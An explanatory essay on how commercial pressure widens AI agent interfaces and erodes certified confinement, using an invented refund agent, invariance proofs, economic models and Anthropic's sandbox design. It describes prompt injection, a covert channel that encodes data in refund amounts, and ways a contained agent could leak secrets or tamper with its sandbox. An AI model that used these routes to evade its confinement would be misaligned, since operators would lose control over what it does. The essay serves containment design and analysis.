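# Commercial pressure to widen AI agent interfaces and the erosion of certified confinement

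## What a certified interface promises

An AI agent is a language model inside a program that lets it take actions, often many in a row. A firm that uses an agent can restrict it to a short list of actions, and someone can then certify a limit on what it can do, for instance that it cannot pay out more than a certain sum or send records outside the company. Critics argue that customers prefer agents with broader access, so vendors add tools and permissions until the certification no longer describes the products they sell. That argument depends partly on economics and partly on what the certification covers.

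### Agents, tools and interfaces

A language model by itself only produces text. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) describes how an agent gets from text to action. Ordinary software, called the harness, runs the model in a loop. In each round, the model receives its context, which is the original request plus everything that tools have returned so far, and outputs the name of a tool and the input to run it on. The harness runs the tool, adds the result to the context and repeats the loop until the model stops. So when an agent refunds a customer, the model writes a request and the harness calls the payment system, and ordinary code can block the refund between those two steps.

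A tool is a function the agent can call to read, compute or change something outside the model. The dominant open standard for connecting agents to tools is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), under which programs called MCP servers offer the tools. Each tool has a name, a plain-language description and an input schema, which is a machine-readable statement of the arguments it accepts. Tools with similar schemas can allow very different actions. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) includes among its examples a weather lookup and a database tool that both take a string of text. The weather lookup's string names a city, while the database tool's string is a query in SQL, the standard database language. Such a query can read or delete a whole table if the account running it has permission.

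An agent's interface is the full set of actions, arguments, permissions and incoming data through which it interacts with the outside world. This describes what the agent can do better than a list of tools does. Permissions are included because the same tool can do more damage with an administrator's password. The interface also covers incoming data because a language model can take instructions from any text it reads, including text an attacker wrote for that purpose (an attack called prompt injection).

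Some tools give an agent an unconstrained environment, such as a shell (which runs any command on a computer), a browser, or control of the whole machine. Each of these general-purpose tools counts as one entry on a list, but they put a mathematical limit on certification. Franco and Gershenson prove that no algorithm can decide, for agents with a general computing device, whether a given agent will ever run a dangerous program. Suppose an agent first runs some harmless program *p* and, if *p* ever finishes, runs a dangerous program *q*. Predicting whether this agent is dangerous then means predicting whether *p* finishes, which is the halting problem, and no algorithm solves that in general. If memory and running time are limited, the question is computable but still intractable in the worst case. They conclude that certifications of agents can only ever be imperfect, which seems right for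 agents with a shell. However, the proof applies only to agents whose tools can run arbitrary programs, so it doesn't cover an agent with three fixed functions.

### Confinement, and three things people call a certificate

Confinement means restricting an agent so that all its effects pass through a chosen interface. The term comes from *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), in which Lampson asked how a customer could run someone else's program on confidential data and be sure that it passed none of the data back to the program's owner. He pointed out that confinement is a constraint on a program while it runs, not a property of the program itself. The same model can therefore be confined in one product and unconfined in another.

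Any guarantee about a confined agent assumes that every outside effect available to the agent passes through the verified interface. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) calls this assumption effect exclusivity. If the agent can reach an open network connection on its host computer by another path, the guarantee fails even if the analysis of the tools is flawless.

A certificate is a statement that a system has a given property under given assumptions. In practice, people use the word for a mathematical proof, an audit result or an official approval, and switching between these meanings causes much confusion.

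A proof about an agent shows that if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the agent's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) gives this form for verification theorems generally. The proof covers every case in which φ holds, including those nobody thought of. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) adds that other people should be able to check such a proof, and divides its inputs into a model of the world and a specification of which effects are acceptable. Machine-checked proofs of this kind now exist for at least one small agent framework, which Moon and Varshney verified.

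An audit is weaker and much more common. Someone inspects and tests the system and reports what they found. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of ChatGPT. OpenAI evaluated it for months, but users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. Moon and Varshney class the sandboxes that isolate an agent's process from the rest of the computer as audited but not verified. They point to "Copy Fail", a flaw in the Linux kernel that was present for nearly a decade before anyone disclosed it.

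Approval is a legal act by which an authority, or a body acting under its rules, accepts that a product may go on the market or into service, as happens with aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices. It can rest on proofs and audits, usually many audits, but unlike them it can determine whether a firm may sell the product.

Changes to a product affect proofs, audit reports and approvals differently. A proof remains true but may no longer apply to the product. An audit report covers the product only as it was on a particular date. An approval may remain in place on paper while engineers replace the software it covers.

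### An invented refund agent

Suppose a shop has a customer-service agent with exactly three tools, which let it read an order, draft a reply and refund up to £50. An employee reads each draft before sending it. The shop runs the language model on its own machines, because if the model were hosted elsewhere, every order the agent read would be sent outside the shop.

The shop wants a certificate for two properties. The first, the refund ceiling, is that the total refunded on any one order never exceeds £50. The second, the data property, is that no customer data leaves the firm through the agent except the payment details the bank needs for a refund.

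Commercial products come close to this. *Understanding Cedar policies*, a documentation page from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes a refund tool for agents that only a user called John may use, and only for refunds of $500 or less. The system denies every action unless a written policy permits it, which is the right default for confinement. But it evaluates each request only by its user, tool and arguments. Nothing in the example counts earlier refunds, so ten requests for $499 on the same order would all pass. This isn't a fault in the product, since the stated requirement covers single refunds, but the shop's ceiling applies to a running total and needs a system that tracks it. The example also contains a small error, which illustrates Russell and colleagues' point that writing a correct specification can be harder than writing correct code. The requirement allows refunds of $500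 or less, but the one-line policy permits only amounts below $500, so the system would deny a refund of exactly $500.

### Every action: forward invariance

The mathematics behind a guarantee like the shop's comes from the theory of dynamical systems. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces it to work Nagumo published in the 1940s on the conditions under which a system remains inside a set.

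Let *x* be the state of the system, which for the shop includes the amount already refunded on each order. Let *a* be an action of the agent, from the set *A* of actions the interface allows. Let *w* be a disturbance from a set *W*, meaning everything else that may happen: a customer writes in, an employee edits an order, the network stalls. The function *f* gives the next state. Finally, let *C* be the set of acceptable states. Then *C* is forward invariant if

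f(x, a, w) ∈ C   for every x ∈ C, every a ∈ A and every w ∈ W.

A system that starts in *C* is still in *C* after one step, therefore after two, and so on for as long as it runs. *Forward Invariance of Sets for Hybrid Dynamical Systems (Part I)* (2018) distinguishes a robust property, where every possible history stays in the set whatever the disturbance, from a weak one, where at least one history from each starting point stays in it. A guarantee about an untrusted agent needs the robust property.

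The refund ceiling has a short proof. Let *r* be the amount already refunded on an order, so that *C* is the set of states in which *r* ≤ 50 for every order. The refund tool receives an amount *m* and pays only if *m* is not negative and *r* + *m* ≤ 50. If it pays, the new total is *r* + *m*, which is at most 50 by the test. If it refuses, the total doesn't change. No other tool changes the total, so no action leads out of *C*. If the test were only *m* ≤ 50, a per-request check, the proof would fail at the payment step, because a request for £40 on an order with £30 already refunded would pass and bring the total to £70.

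The guarantee is valuable to the shop because it holds for every *a*. The proof makes no assumptions about the language model's training, ability or goals. If a customer's message persuades the model to request a £5,000 refund, the request still fails the test. The ceiling would hold even if the shop replaced the model with next year's version or a random number generator, so the shop doesn't need to trust the agent.

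The guarantee covers only what Moon and Varshney call boundary-enforceable properties, which concern actions, their arguments and the recorded state. It does not cover whether a drafted reply is true or whether a customer deserved a refund. An agent that refunded £50 on each of ten thousand orders would cost the shop £500,000 without leaving *C*.

Russell and colleagues describe two ways a verified system can still go wrong, and both are easy to find here. The assumption φ may be false. For example, if the payment provider receives a repeated request after a network failure and pays twice, the shop's ledger shows £50 but the customer has £100. Or the requirement ψ may be wrong. If the shop meant its ceiling to apply per customer but wrote it per order, a customer can exceed the intended limit by splitting a purchase into four orders.

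The data property is harder to define precisely than the ceiling. Lampson's examples of leaks included the bill that a program's owner receives, because the program can encode information in the amount. The refund agent has the same channel in the other direction. There are 5,001 possible amounts in pence from nothing to £50, which can carry a little over 12 bits of information, so the agent can use a refund of £4.17 to send a dishonest customer three digits of somebody else's telephone number. Lampson's remedy was to let the caller determine what goes into such a channel. The shop could do likewise by having ordinary code compute the refund from the price of the returned item, with the agent choosing only the item. That choice could still leak a little information, but the shop could limit the leak to a certain number of bits per order and honestly certify that limit, which it could not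 do for a promise of "no data".

### Some action: the trusted controller

Engineers also prove safety for cars and walking robots, and there the mathematics looks similar but has one quantifier changed. The usual tool is the control barrier function, the subject of Ames and colleagues' survey. It is a function *h* of the state that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its edge. In essence, *h* qualifies if in every state there is at least one input *u* for which

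dh/dt ≥ −α(h(x)),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Well inside the set *h* may fall quickly, near the edge only slowly, and at the edge not at all. One safe input is enough, because the engineer also builds the controller and can make it pick that input.

*Characterization, Verification and Computation of Robust Controlled Invariants for Monotone Dynamical Systems* (Saoud and Arcak, 2023) gives the version for systems that move in steps, which is easier to compare with the shop's. It requires that for every state *x* in the set, there is an input *u* in the set of inputs *U* that keeps the next state in the set for every disturbance *w*. The paper notes that such a set stays safe if the engineer enlarges *U* or shrinks the range of disturbances, and omits the proof because it is easy. A controller can always ignore new options. For example, a car that could only brake can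 still brake in the same way once it is also able to steer.

For the refund agent, the quantifier in front of the action is "every", as it is for the disturbance, so the untrusted agent is mathematically a disturbance. More actions help a trusted controller, but Saoud and Arcak's observation is reversed here, because removing actions preserves the guarantee and adding them may destroy it. *On the Degree of Safety* (2026) makes the underlying general distinction between whether some controller could keep the state in a set and whether the state does stay there under the controller actually in use.

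Barrier functions can still be used with untrusted agents. Ames and colleagues describe a filter that replaces another controller's proposed input with the nearest safe one. If such a filter sits downstream of an agent, safety depends on the filter and no longer on what the agent proposes. The shop's refund test is a crude filter of this sort, though it refuses unsafe proposals instead of correcting them. The filter has to see every command and have a correct model of what each one does. If it has no model of a command, the engineer is again without a safety guarantee.

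### Five ways to widen the refund agent

Widening is any change that lets an agent do or receive more than the certificate's assumptions allow. Suppose the shop has its certificate and business is good.

1. A new tool. The shop adds a parcel tracker so that the agent can tell customers where their goods are. It looks like a tool that only reads. To look up a parcel, though, it sends an order number and a postcode to the courier's server, and the data property fails on the first call. The refund ceiling survives, since the tracker never touches the refund total.

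2. A larger argument range. A manager raises the limit from £50 to £500. The agent has the same tools as before, under the same names. AWS shows elsewhere in its documentation how small such an edit can be: a similar refund policy appears there with a limit of 1000, and the limit is a single number in a text file.

3. A looser permission. At first the order tool opens only the orders of the customer who is writing in. People ask about gifts and about parcels for their parents, so the shop lets the tool open any order. Neither property fails at once, but any small leak, such as the one through refund amounts, now reaches every customer's data.

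4. A tool that changes behind the same name. An outside supplier maintains the order tool, and its new release copies each lookup to the supplier's own server for "diagnostics". Under MCP a server's list of tools may change over time, and servers should notify subscribed clients when it does. Here the list has not changed. The fields that make up a tool's definition include its name, description and schemas, and none of them identifies the code that runs when the agent calls it.

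5. A removed approval step. The employee who reads the drafts has approved the last two thousand without a correction, and the shop lets the agent send its own replies. No tool has a new name or a new argument, yet drafting has become sending. MCP recommends that a human be able to refuse tool calls but does not require it. The data property now depends on what the model chooses to write, which is exactly what the proof had been able to leave out.

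Only the parcel tracker would be a new entry in the shop's list of tools. Someone in the shop wants each change for a sensible reason, and none of the changes needs an attacker or a misbehaving model.

People disagree about whether changes like these are inevitable and whether certification can keep up with them. Those who think widening is inevitable expect a shop that refuses the parcel tracker to lose its customers to one that accepts it, while their opponents expect some buyers to pay for the refusal. How much this commercial dispute matters depends on how an added tool affects the proof and how quickly someone can redo the affected part, which is called re-certification. If the shop could re-certify in an afternoon, it could accept every requested change that left its two properties provable. But if re-certification takes months and the tools change weekly, even mild commercial pressure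 is enough to leave the shop with a certificate for an agent it no longer runs.

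## The case that narrow agents lose to broad ones

The idea that commercial pressure undoes confinement began as a dispute over whether AI systems should act at all. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had proposed that even very advanced AI could remain a "tool". A tool calculates which action would score best on some measure and shows it to a person, while an agent also carries out the action. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which ranks routes but does not drive the car. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the independent researcher Gwern replied that tools would lose to agents because agents act without waiting for a person and also become more intelligent, since they can choose what to learn from.

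### Faster action and better learning

The argument about action rests on Amdahl's law, the rule in computer engineering that speeding up one step of a process helps only in proportion to that step's share of the total time. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, no improvement to the software can make the whole system more than twice as fast. Suppose the refund agent's model drafts a reply in 5 seconds and the employee takes 55 seconds to read it. An infinitely fast model would cut the total from 60 seconds to 55, but removing the employee would cut it to 5. As models get faster, the approval step accounts for a larger share of the delay, so the shop gains relatively more by dropping it.

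Gwern adds that the person may stop contributing anything. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer assistance, grandmasters at first chose most moves themselves and used the program to check for blunders. Later they left most of the play to the program and picked among its suggestions. From about 2007, human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. But chess produces a clear result after every game, so a useless supervisor is easy to notice. If a shop's employee has approved two thousand drafts in a row, the shop can't tell whether she is redundant or just hasn't yet seen a draft she needs to reject.

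Gwern considers the argument about intelligence more important. The textbook example is finding the point on a line where the labels change from "no" to "yes". A learner that receives random labelled points needs on the order of 1/ε of them to locate the change to within ε. If it can pick its own points, it can halve the remaining interval each time and needs only about log(1/ε). For an accuracy of one in a thousand, that means roughly a thousand examples against ten. Gwern finds similar gains throughout machine learning, where a system can choose which parts of its input to attend to, how long to compute, which examples to train on, which design to try next and which experiments to run. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict moves in records of human games, and then went from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself, which took it into positions no human game had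 contained. (Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, disputes this half of the argument and credits most of the intelligence to prediction on fixed data.)

Gwern also offers a short proof that agents can't be worse than tools. An agent can always decline to act, so it can match any tool, and it can do better wherever action helps. The proof assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. The reasoning is the same as for the trusted controller. It shows how well the best possible broad agent would perform, but it doesn't establish what anyone could guarantee about the untrusted agent a shop buys.

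He expects people to prefer agents unless they are considerably worse, but he allows that regulation, fear of rare disasters and worries about correlated failures "may slow or stop the adoption of Agent AIs". He claims that the pressure to adopt agents will always be there, even if they don't win everywhere.

### People with tools, and tools that give advice

In *Agency*, a sequence of posts on the forum LessWrong, Kokotajlo (2021) extends the argument to people who work with AI tools. Once human-level AI agents are possible, he claims, they will beat such partnerships in every important competition, including those for money, power and knowledge. He argues that better tools won't keep people ahead, because agents can use the same tools. The only remaining difference is the person, and he supposes that AI can do whatever the person does, faster and better. He compares the person to a passenger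 in a car, whose muscles add nothing to the engine's power.

The conclusion follows almost directly from that supposition, but the supposition is a strong one. An employee who can spot a forged receipt that the model misses still contributes to the work. Kokotajlo himself called the theory a beta version at best and said he had offered analogies and intuitions, nothing like a proof or a decisive empirical study.

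Stuart Armstrong's short post *Tools want to become agents* argues that a tool AI's own advice can create pressure to turn it into an agent. The best plan for reaching a goal makes good use of the available resources, and the AI doing the planning is one of them. For many goals, then, the best plan a tool can offer is to let it act as an agent. If the shop asks its model how to answer customers sooner, a good answer is to stop having an employee read the drafts. The model needs no hidden motive to give this answer, because skipping the review does make replies faster, which is what the shop asked for.

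A commenter objected that a tool told to do one thing and stop would not turn itself into an agent. Armstrong replied that a system can propose a plan and stop, and the plan may still make it an agent. But somebody has to accept the plan, so the argument depends on what people find reasonable. Another commenter asked how to keep people from making a tool more of an agent when "each little bit seems like a good idea at the time". That question is closer to the shop's situation than Armstrong's original argument is.

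*Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AI companies make their systems agentic because users want agents and investors are excited about them. Its evidence includes 2025 announcements by OpenAI, Microsoft, xAI and Google. The announcements are good evidence of what the companies wanted to sell, but they give little indication of whether a customer offered both a confined agent and a broad one will choose the broad one.

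### RAND's two worlds

Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, put numbers on the dispute for the research organisation RAND. He compared two imagined economies from 2025 to 2045. In "Tool World", AI makes human workers and researchers more productive but never works independently. In "Agent World", AI agents count as workers and researchers themselves, and output is

Y = K^α · [A · (L_H + ω·L_AI)]^(1−α).

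Here *K* is capital, α is capital's share of output, *A* is the level of technology, *L_H* is the number of human workers, *L_AI* is the number of AI agents, and ω is how many human workers one agent is worth. The equation for Tool World is the same but without the term for agents. Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations, drawing the uncertain quantities at random from wide ranges (1 to 10 for ω, for example).

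Agent World grew faster than Tool World by 3.8 percentage points a year on average, and by 2.6 points at the median. Its output in 2045 averaged about 3.6 times that of Tool World, but a minority of runs with explosive growth raised that average. At the median growth rates of 4.6% for Agent World and 2.0% for Tool World, Agent World's economy would be only about 1.65 times as large after twenty years. In about 2% of runs, Tool World grew faster because agents were inefficient and short of computing power.

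The set-up largely determines the direction of the result, as Sytsma acknowledges. Human population limits growth in Tool World by definition, and Agent World removes that limit. He also assumes that the agents are safe, that each is at least as productive as a person and can replace a worker perfectly, and that the transition causes no disruption. He presents the two worlds as extremes that bound the possibilities, not as predictions.

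The model contains no competing firms or countries, so it is not evidence that a firm that stays with tools loses its customers. It also gives little support to gradual widening, such as a shop adding a parcel tracker. In the model, economies where agents made up 10–50% of researchers gained only marginally, and the large gains came above 90%.

Sytsma also calculated that staying in Tool World until 2045 would be justified if its safety and other unmodelled benefits were worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times current annual GDP, depending on how risk-averse the decision-maker is. He points out that this is a low bar if the alternative carries a risk of catastrophe. But his calculation is for a planner who chooses for a whole society and bears every cost, unlike a shop choosing tools for its refund agent.

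### From "agents beat tools" to "certified interfaces widen"

Even if everything Gwern and Kokotajlo argue is correct, it follows only that the shop should prefer an agent to a system that gives advice. The refund system is already an agent, so their arguments don't establish that its three tools will become thirty.

Much of the advantage Gwern describes also comes from changes that don't widen the interface. A developer can let a model choose its own training examples in the laboratory and then sell it behind three fixed functions. YouTube, one of his examples, replaced a system that predicted the next video with one trained by reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards. The lead author of that work called it the site's largest single launch improvement in two years, yet the new system still only recommended videos. Other items on Gwern's list do widen the interface, such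 as letting a system use outside software, large databases or the internet while it works.

To conclude that certified interfaces will widen, the argument needs four more premises:

1. Buyers see completed tasks but not the guarantee.
2. Each widening is small.
3. Its benefit is immediate and goes to the firm that widens.
4. Its harm is rare, comes late or falls on others.

Decent evidence supports the premise about buyers. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) observes that agent benchmarks typically measure reasoning, tool choice and task completion rates. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of publicly available agents as of December 2025, found a gap between what developers disclose about capability and what they disclose about safety, and judged it unlikely to close on its own.

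George Akerlof's "The Market for Lemons" (1970) is the classic account of what can happen when buyers can't observe quality. Suppose a certified agent costs £9 a month to supply and is worth £10 to a buyer, while an uncertified one costs £5 and is worth £6. If buyers can't tell them apart but know that half are certified, they will pay at most £8. The certified vendor would lose at least £1 on each sale, so it leaves the market, and buyers will then pay at most £6 for the uncertified agents that remain. Buyers can no longer get the certified agent, even though each would have paid enough to cover its cost. Making the guarantee visible would solve this problem, but it won't help if buyers don't care about the guarantee.

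Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, tested how people choose in such a market. Over ten rounds, participants worked on three kinds of task, such as spotting deceptive hotel reviews, and could delegate decisions to an AI system from a pool of ten, some of them poor. Participants who had no information about quality used AI too little when poor systems were rare and too much when they were common, and they learned little from experience. Those who saw each system's accuracy but not the quality of its data avoided poor systems well enough to offset a doubling in their number. Even participants with complete information delegated only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time.

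So even an incomplete label can change what people choose, which weakens the premise wherever someone credible labels confinement. But the label in the experiment described accuracy, and participants felt the effects of accuracy within a few rounds. Erlei and colleagues did not test a label about a loss that happens once in ten thousand tasks, and such a label would probably have less effect.

Some additions to an agent's interface are small, such as a parcel tracker, and others are large, such as a shell. Widening doesn't strictly require small steps, because a firm will take a large one if it pays enough. The small size of most steps mainly explains why nobody stops to re-certify, but it can also hide how changes interact. Suppose two changes to the refund agent each bring in 10p per task. Letting it open any customer's order has an expected cost of 1p while an employee reads every reply.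 Letting it send its own replies also has an expected cost of 1p while it can open only orders belonging to the person writing in. With both changes, a stranger can ask for someone else's address and receive it, and the expected cost is 50p. A manager who compares each change with the original product approves both. If she compared each with the current product, she would refuse whichever came second. The firm could fix this part of the problem by changing its review process.

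Widening an agent's access usually brings a quick benefit. The shop will know within weeks whether fewer customers write to ask where their parcels are. It keeps the gain only until other shops copy the change, after which customers get most of it through better service or lower prices. No single shop can then remove the tracker without offering a worse service than its rivals, so the pressure to keep it can remain after the extra profit is gone. All this assumes that broader access helps the agent complete tasks, which varies from task to task and has to be measured.

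### Who bears the loss

The premise about harm can be made exact with an invented example. Suppose broad access adds £1.00 of value per task and brings a 1 in 10,000 chance of a £20,000 loss. The expected loss is £2.00 per task, so widening destroys £1.00 of value each time on average. Let *v* be the added value, which for now the firm keeps, *p* the chance of the loss, *L* its size and *s* the share of it that the firm bears. The firm profits from widening if

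v > s · p · L.

A firm that bears 30% of the loss gains £1.00 per task from widening its agent's interface and expects to pay £0.60, so it widens the interface. Other people bear the remaining expected loss of £1.40. The break-even share is *v*/(*pL*), which is one half here, so a firm that bears more than half of the loss doesn't widen the interface.

A monopolist would make the same choice, because this calculation doesn't involve competition. To add competition, suppose that rivals have already widened their agents' interfaces without raising prices. The firm can no longer charge the extra £1.00, but it loses half its customers if it refuses to widen. At a profit of £3 per task, refusing costs it £1.50 per task, so it widens unless it bears more than three-quarters of the loss. At a profit of £1 per task, refusing costs only £0.50, so it refuses if it bears more than a quarter of the loss.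 Competition therefore makes widening more likely only if the profit at risk is larger than the extra amount the firm could otherwise have charged.

| Firm's situation | Gain from widening, per task | Loss the firm expects to pay, per task | Does it widen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bears 30% of the loss | £1.00 | £0.60 | Yes |
| Bears 70% | £1.00 | £1.40 | No |
| Bears 70%, would lose half its customers, earns £3 per task | £1.50 | £1.40 | Yes |
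| Bears 70%, would lose half its customers, earns £1 per task | £0.50 | £1.40 | No |
| Legally owes the whole loss but has only £5,000 | £1.00 | £0.50 | Yes |
| Bears the whole loss but believes the chance is 1 in 50,000 | £1.00 | £0.40 | Yes |

A firm can easily form the mistaken belief in the last row. If it handles 1,000 tasks a month, it has about a 90% chance of seeing no loss in its first month, and on average it waits ten months for one. If it bears the whole loss, widening is worthwhile only if the true chance of a loss is below 1 in 20,000 per task. To be 95% confident of that from experience alone, it would need about 60,000 tasks without a loss, which would take five years. So liability can fail to restrain a firm that underestimates the risk, even when the law makes it pay for the whole loss.

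*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) presents a more general version of this argument. Competing firms choose how many agents to deploy and how much to spend on verifying them. The critical variable is the "priced liability wedge", the degree to which unverified risk affects a firm's profits. Insurance requirements, legal enforcement, disclosure rules and damage to reputation increase the wedge. As it approaches zero, spending on verification falls towards the minimum feasible level. This is theory, like the invented example, and doesn't establish how large the wedge is for real vendors.

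A firm may often pay only a small share of the cost of the harm its agent causes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an agent that orders the wrong supplies after misreading a vendor's web page. The mistake can affect rival vendors, the manufacturer and even the safety of workers, none of whom authorised the agent. Liability can move the cost back to whoever caused the harm only if someone can trace it, and here the causes include the page, the system that retrieved it, the model, the permission to place orders and the review process that let the mistake repeat. Without a record of each decision, a firm may pay far less than the share the law assigns to it.

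But developers evidently expect some liability for what their agents do. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that one developer has warned investors of possible claims over its agents' autonomous actions "even where the customer configured, deployed, or supervised the agent". It also reports that banks have begun to block external AI agents from customer accounts. This directly reduces *v*, because permission to use a bank account is worth nothing to an agent the bank blocks.

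Insurance could also affect how much access firms give their agents. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) argues that insurers can't price an agent's risk from which model it uses, because the same model causes different losses in different jobs. A defined role with bounded permissions produces comparable histories, which insurers can use to estimate losses. If insurers adjusted the premium whenever a firm added a tool, the firm would pay for the extra risk from the first month, rather than only after a loss, and wouldn't have to estimate the probability of a loss on its own.

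## The case that narrow interfaces can keep their market

If insurers raised premiums for each tool added to an agent, firms would have one reason to keep their agents narrow. Defenders of narrow systems think there are enough other reasons for such agents to keep a market without that incentive. They argue that customers usually want a finished job, and that giving an agent broad access is often a poor way to deliver one.

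### Drexler's bounded services

The most developed version of this view, Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), predates today's agents. The report, written for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, describes advanced AI as a large collection of services. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines such a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. Examples include translating a document and designing a spacecraft. The collection can do anything without any single service needing every ability, because one of the services is developing new ones.

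Drexler argues that AI development need not end in a self-improving agent with open-ended goals, because such agents are neither inevitable nor too valuable to forgo. He points out that a system must be able to build AI systems before it can improve itself. Its developers could use that ability directly to make whatever product they wanted, inspecting and testing the parts as they went. Putting the whole process inside an agent that rewrites itself would be harder and riskier, and would provide nothing that separate AI services couldn't.

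He also argues that better performance doesn't require looser constraints. When developers optimise a system for a bounded task, they cut the resources it uses for anything else. By this reasoning, a refund agent tuned for speed and cost should lose the tools it rarely uses. But the buyer defines the task. If half of a shop's customers ask where their parcels are, the shop will soon count tracking as part of the job, and optimisation will then favour an agent that can track parcels.

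Drexler's argument supports narrow interfaces less than it first seems to. It is directed at self-modifying agents, and his model allows for useful agents with stable, bounded abilities, which could include a coding agent with a shell. He also expects a service that coordinates the others and gives customers a single, seamless way to use them. That service would need permission to use all the others, so a hundred narrow services could together form one very wide interface. He also doesn't think weak practical incentives will keep people from building general agents. He writes that so many people want to build them that it will probably happen unless someone actively prevents it.

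Drexler had imagined specialised systems working together, but a single language model can now translate, summarise and write code. He later conceded that this weakened, though not decisively, his claim that general agents would be needlessly complex. He also noted that a general model can still fill a focused role. The refund agent, for example, uses a general model behind three functions.

### Barak on specialisation

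Boaz Barak, who disputed Gwern's account of where intelligence comes from, thinks tools and agents mostly specialise in different things rather than compete with each other. A model that predicts text learns from data that already exists, so its developers can run a huge number of training steps. A system that has to act and wait for a reward each time can run far fewer. Barak therefore expects most of the intelligence in any product to come from a large predictor without goals, to which developers add a thin layer that makes it chat, trade shares or write code. For GPT-3.5, he put the predictor's share of the computation at 99.9%. The share is probably lower in recent models, because developers now use far more computation for reinforcement learning.

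Barak expects AI systems to drive cars and execute trades, and he doesn't argue that a human must always be involved. He also doesn't claim that the world could get the same economic benefits from tools alone, so his position is no evidence that confinement would preserve those benefits.

One expensive model seems able to serve many differently confined products. A bank and a games studio can share the model and give it quite different tools. But sharing a model also makes it cheap to widen an interface. The interface is part of the thin layer each vendor adds to the model, so a vendor saves almost nothing by keeping it small. A shop that had to train a separate system to answer questions about parcels might not bother. With a language model, it only has to connect one more function and describe it in a sentence.

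If narrow agents are to keep their market, then, it must be because some buyers or sellers are better off with less access.

### Buyers who carry the loss

A firm that bears most of the loss from widening has good reason to buy a narrow agent. In the earlier cost-sharing example, where broad access added £1.00 of value and £2.00 of expected loss per task, a buyer that bears the whole loss would pay up to £1.00 more per task for the narrow agent than for the broad one, while a buyer that bears only 30% of the loss would still prefer the broad one. Vendors can sell both, and the narrow agent can keep a market even if its only buyers are those for whom a mistake is expensive, such as hospitals and banks.

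These buyers need to know which agents are narrow, so they also have a reason to pay for a certificate. Insurers might ask for one too. But liability restrains widening only if the people who ask for a new tool are also responsible for the losses. A hospital may buy a confined agent because its lawyers insist, and its appointments office may later ask the vendor to connect the calendar. The vendor has little reason to refuse a paying customer, and the lawyers may never hear about the change.

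### A boundary in place of approvals

Gwern argues that human approval slows agents down, so competitors will remove it. Defenders of confinement can accept this and answer that a good boundary makes many of the approvals unnecessary, so narrowing an agent's interface gives it more freedom to act.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a sandbox that the company added to Claude Code, its commercial programming agent. By default, the agent could read files but had to ask before changing one or running most commands, and Anthropic worried about "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying attention to what they approve. The sandbox lets the agent run shell commands without asking if they stay within set limits. By default, the agent can change files only in the current working directory, and it can reach the internet only through a separate program that checks each destination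 against a list. The operating system enforces these limits, which also apply to any program that the agent's commands start.

The limits on network access and file access depend on each other. A compromised agent with open network access could send out the user's private keys, and one with open file access could tamper with the sandbox to reach the network.

Anthropic reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. If a job used to produce 100 prompts and each took ten seconds to answer, that reduction would cut the time a user spends approving commands from almost 17 minutes to less than three. Customers would notice this benefit on the first day, which is rare for a safety measure. However, Anthropic doesn't explain how it measured the reduction, and fewer prompts don't necessarily mean fewer harmful actions or more finished work.

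Most of the remaining prompts are requests to widen the interface, because they appear when the agent tries to go outside the sandbox. The user can allow the attempt, and can also add directories and internet addresses to the permitted list. A user who sees 16 prompts instead of 100 may read each more carefully, but a certificate based on the original list would lapse as soon as the user approved a new address.

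A version of Claude Code that runs on Anthropic's servers is stricter about uploading code to GitHub, a code-hosting service. It keeps the user's real GitHub credentials outside the sandbox. When the agent tries to upload code, a separate program attaches the real credentials only after checking, among other things, that the upload goes to the permitted branch of the project. This works much like the shop's refund test.

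Anthropic claimed in 2025 that its sandbox would fully isolate even a successful prompt injection. Its later account is more cautious. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026), the company still prefers fixed limits to relying on prompts or the model's behaviour, but it describes failures that made it revise its designs. Some of these failures occurred over outgoing connections that the design permitted. If the permitted destinations include a site where anyone can post text, the agent can leak a secret there without breaking any rule.

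A boundary can replace only some of the refund agent's approvals. Nobody has to approve a £30 refund if code enforces the ceiling. But limits on files or network addresses can't replace the employee who reads the drafts to check that they are true and reveal nothing about another customer.

### Cheaper testing

Narrow agents should also cost less to test. Drexler argues that systems made of distinct parts let developers test each part and the whole, reuse parts that have proved reliable, and have independent systems look for faults. He also warns that combinations of well-behaved services could produce behaviour nobody intended, so testing the parts alone isn't enough.

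A small interface helps most by limiting how many ways tools can be combined. Three tools form 3 pairs, while thirty form 435. With three tools, an agent can make 243 different sequences of five calls. With thirty, it can make 24.3 million, even ignoring the arguments to each call. A shell has no fixed list of tools, so its combinations can't be counted this way.

Suppose it costs £100 to test one pair of tools for harmful interactions, so that the narrow agent costs £300 to test and the broad one £43,500, and suppose breadth is worth £1.00 per task. Over a million tasks, the broad agent's tests add about 4p per task, which is small compared with the value of breadth. Over 10,000 tasks, they add £4.35, and the narrow agent is the better buy. The saving therefore matters most for specialised products with few users, and for products whose makers must repeat the tests whenever the model changes.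 It also depends on somebody demanding the tests, because otherwise vendors can sell untested agents.

### How Android apps gained permissions and lost some

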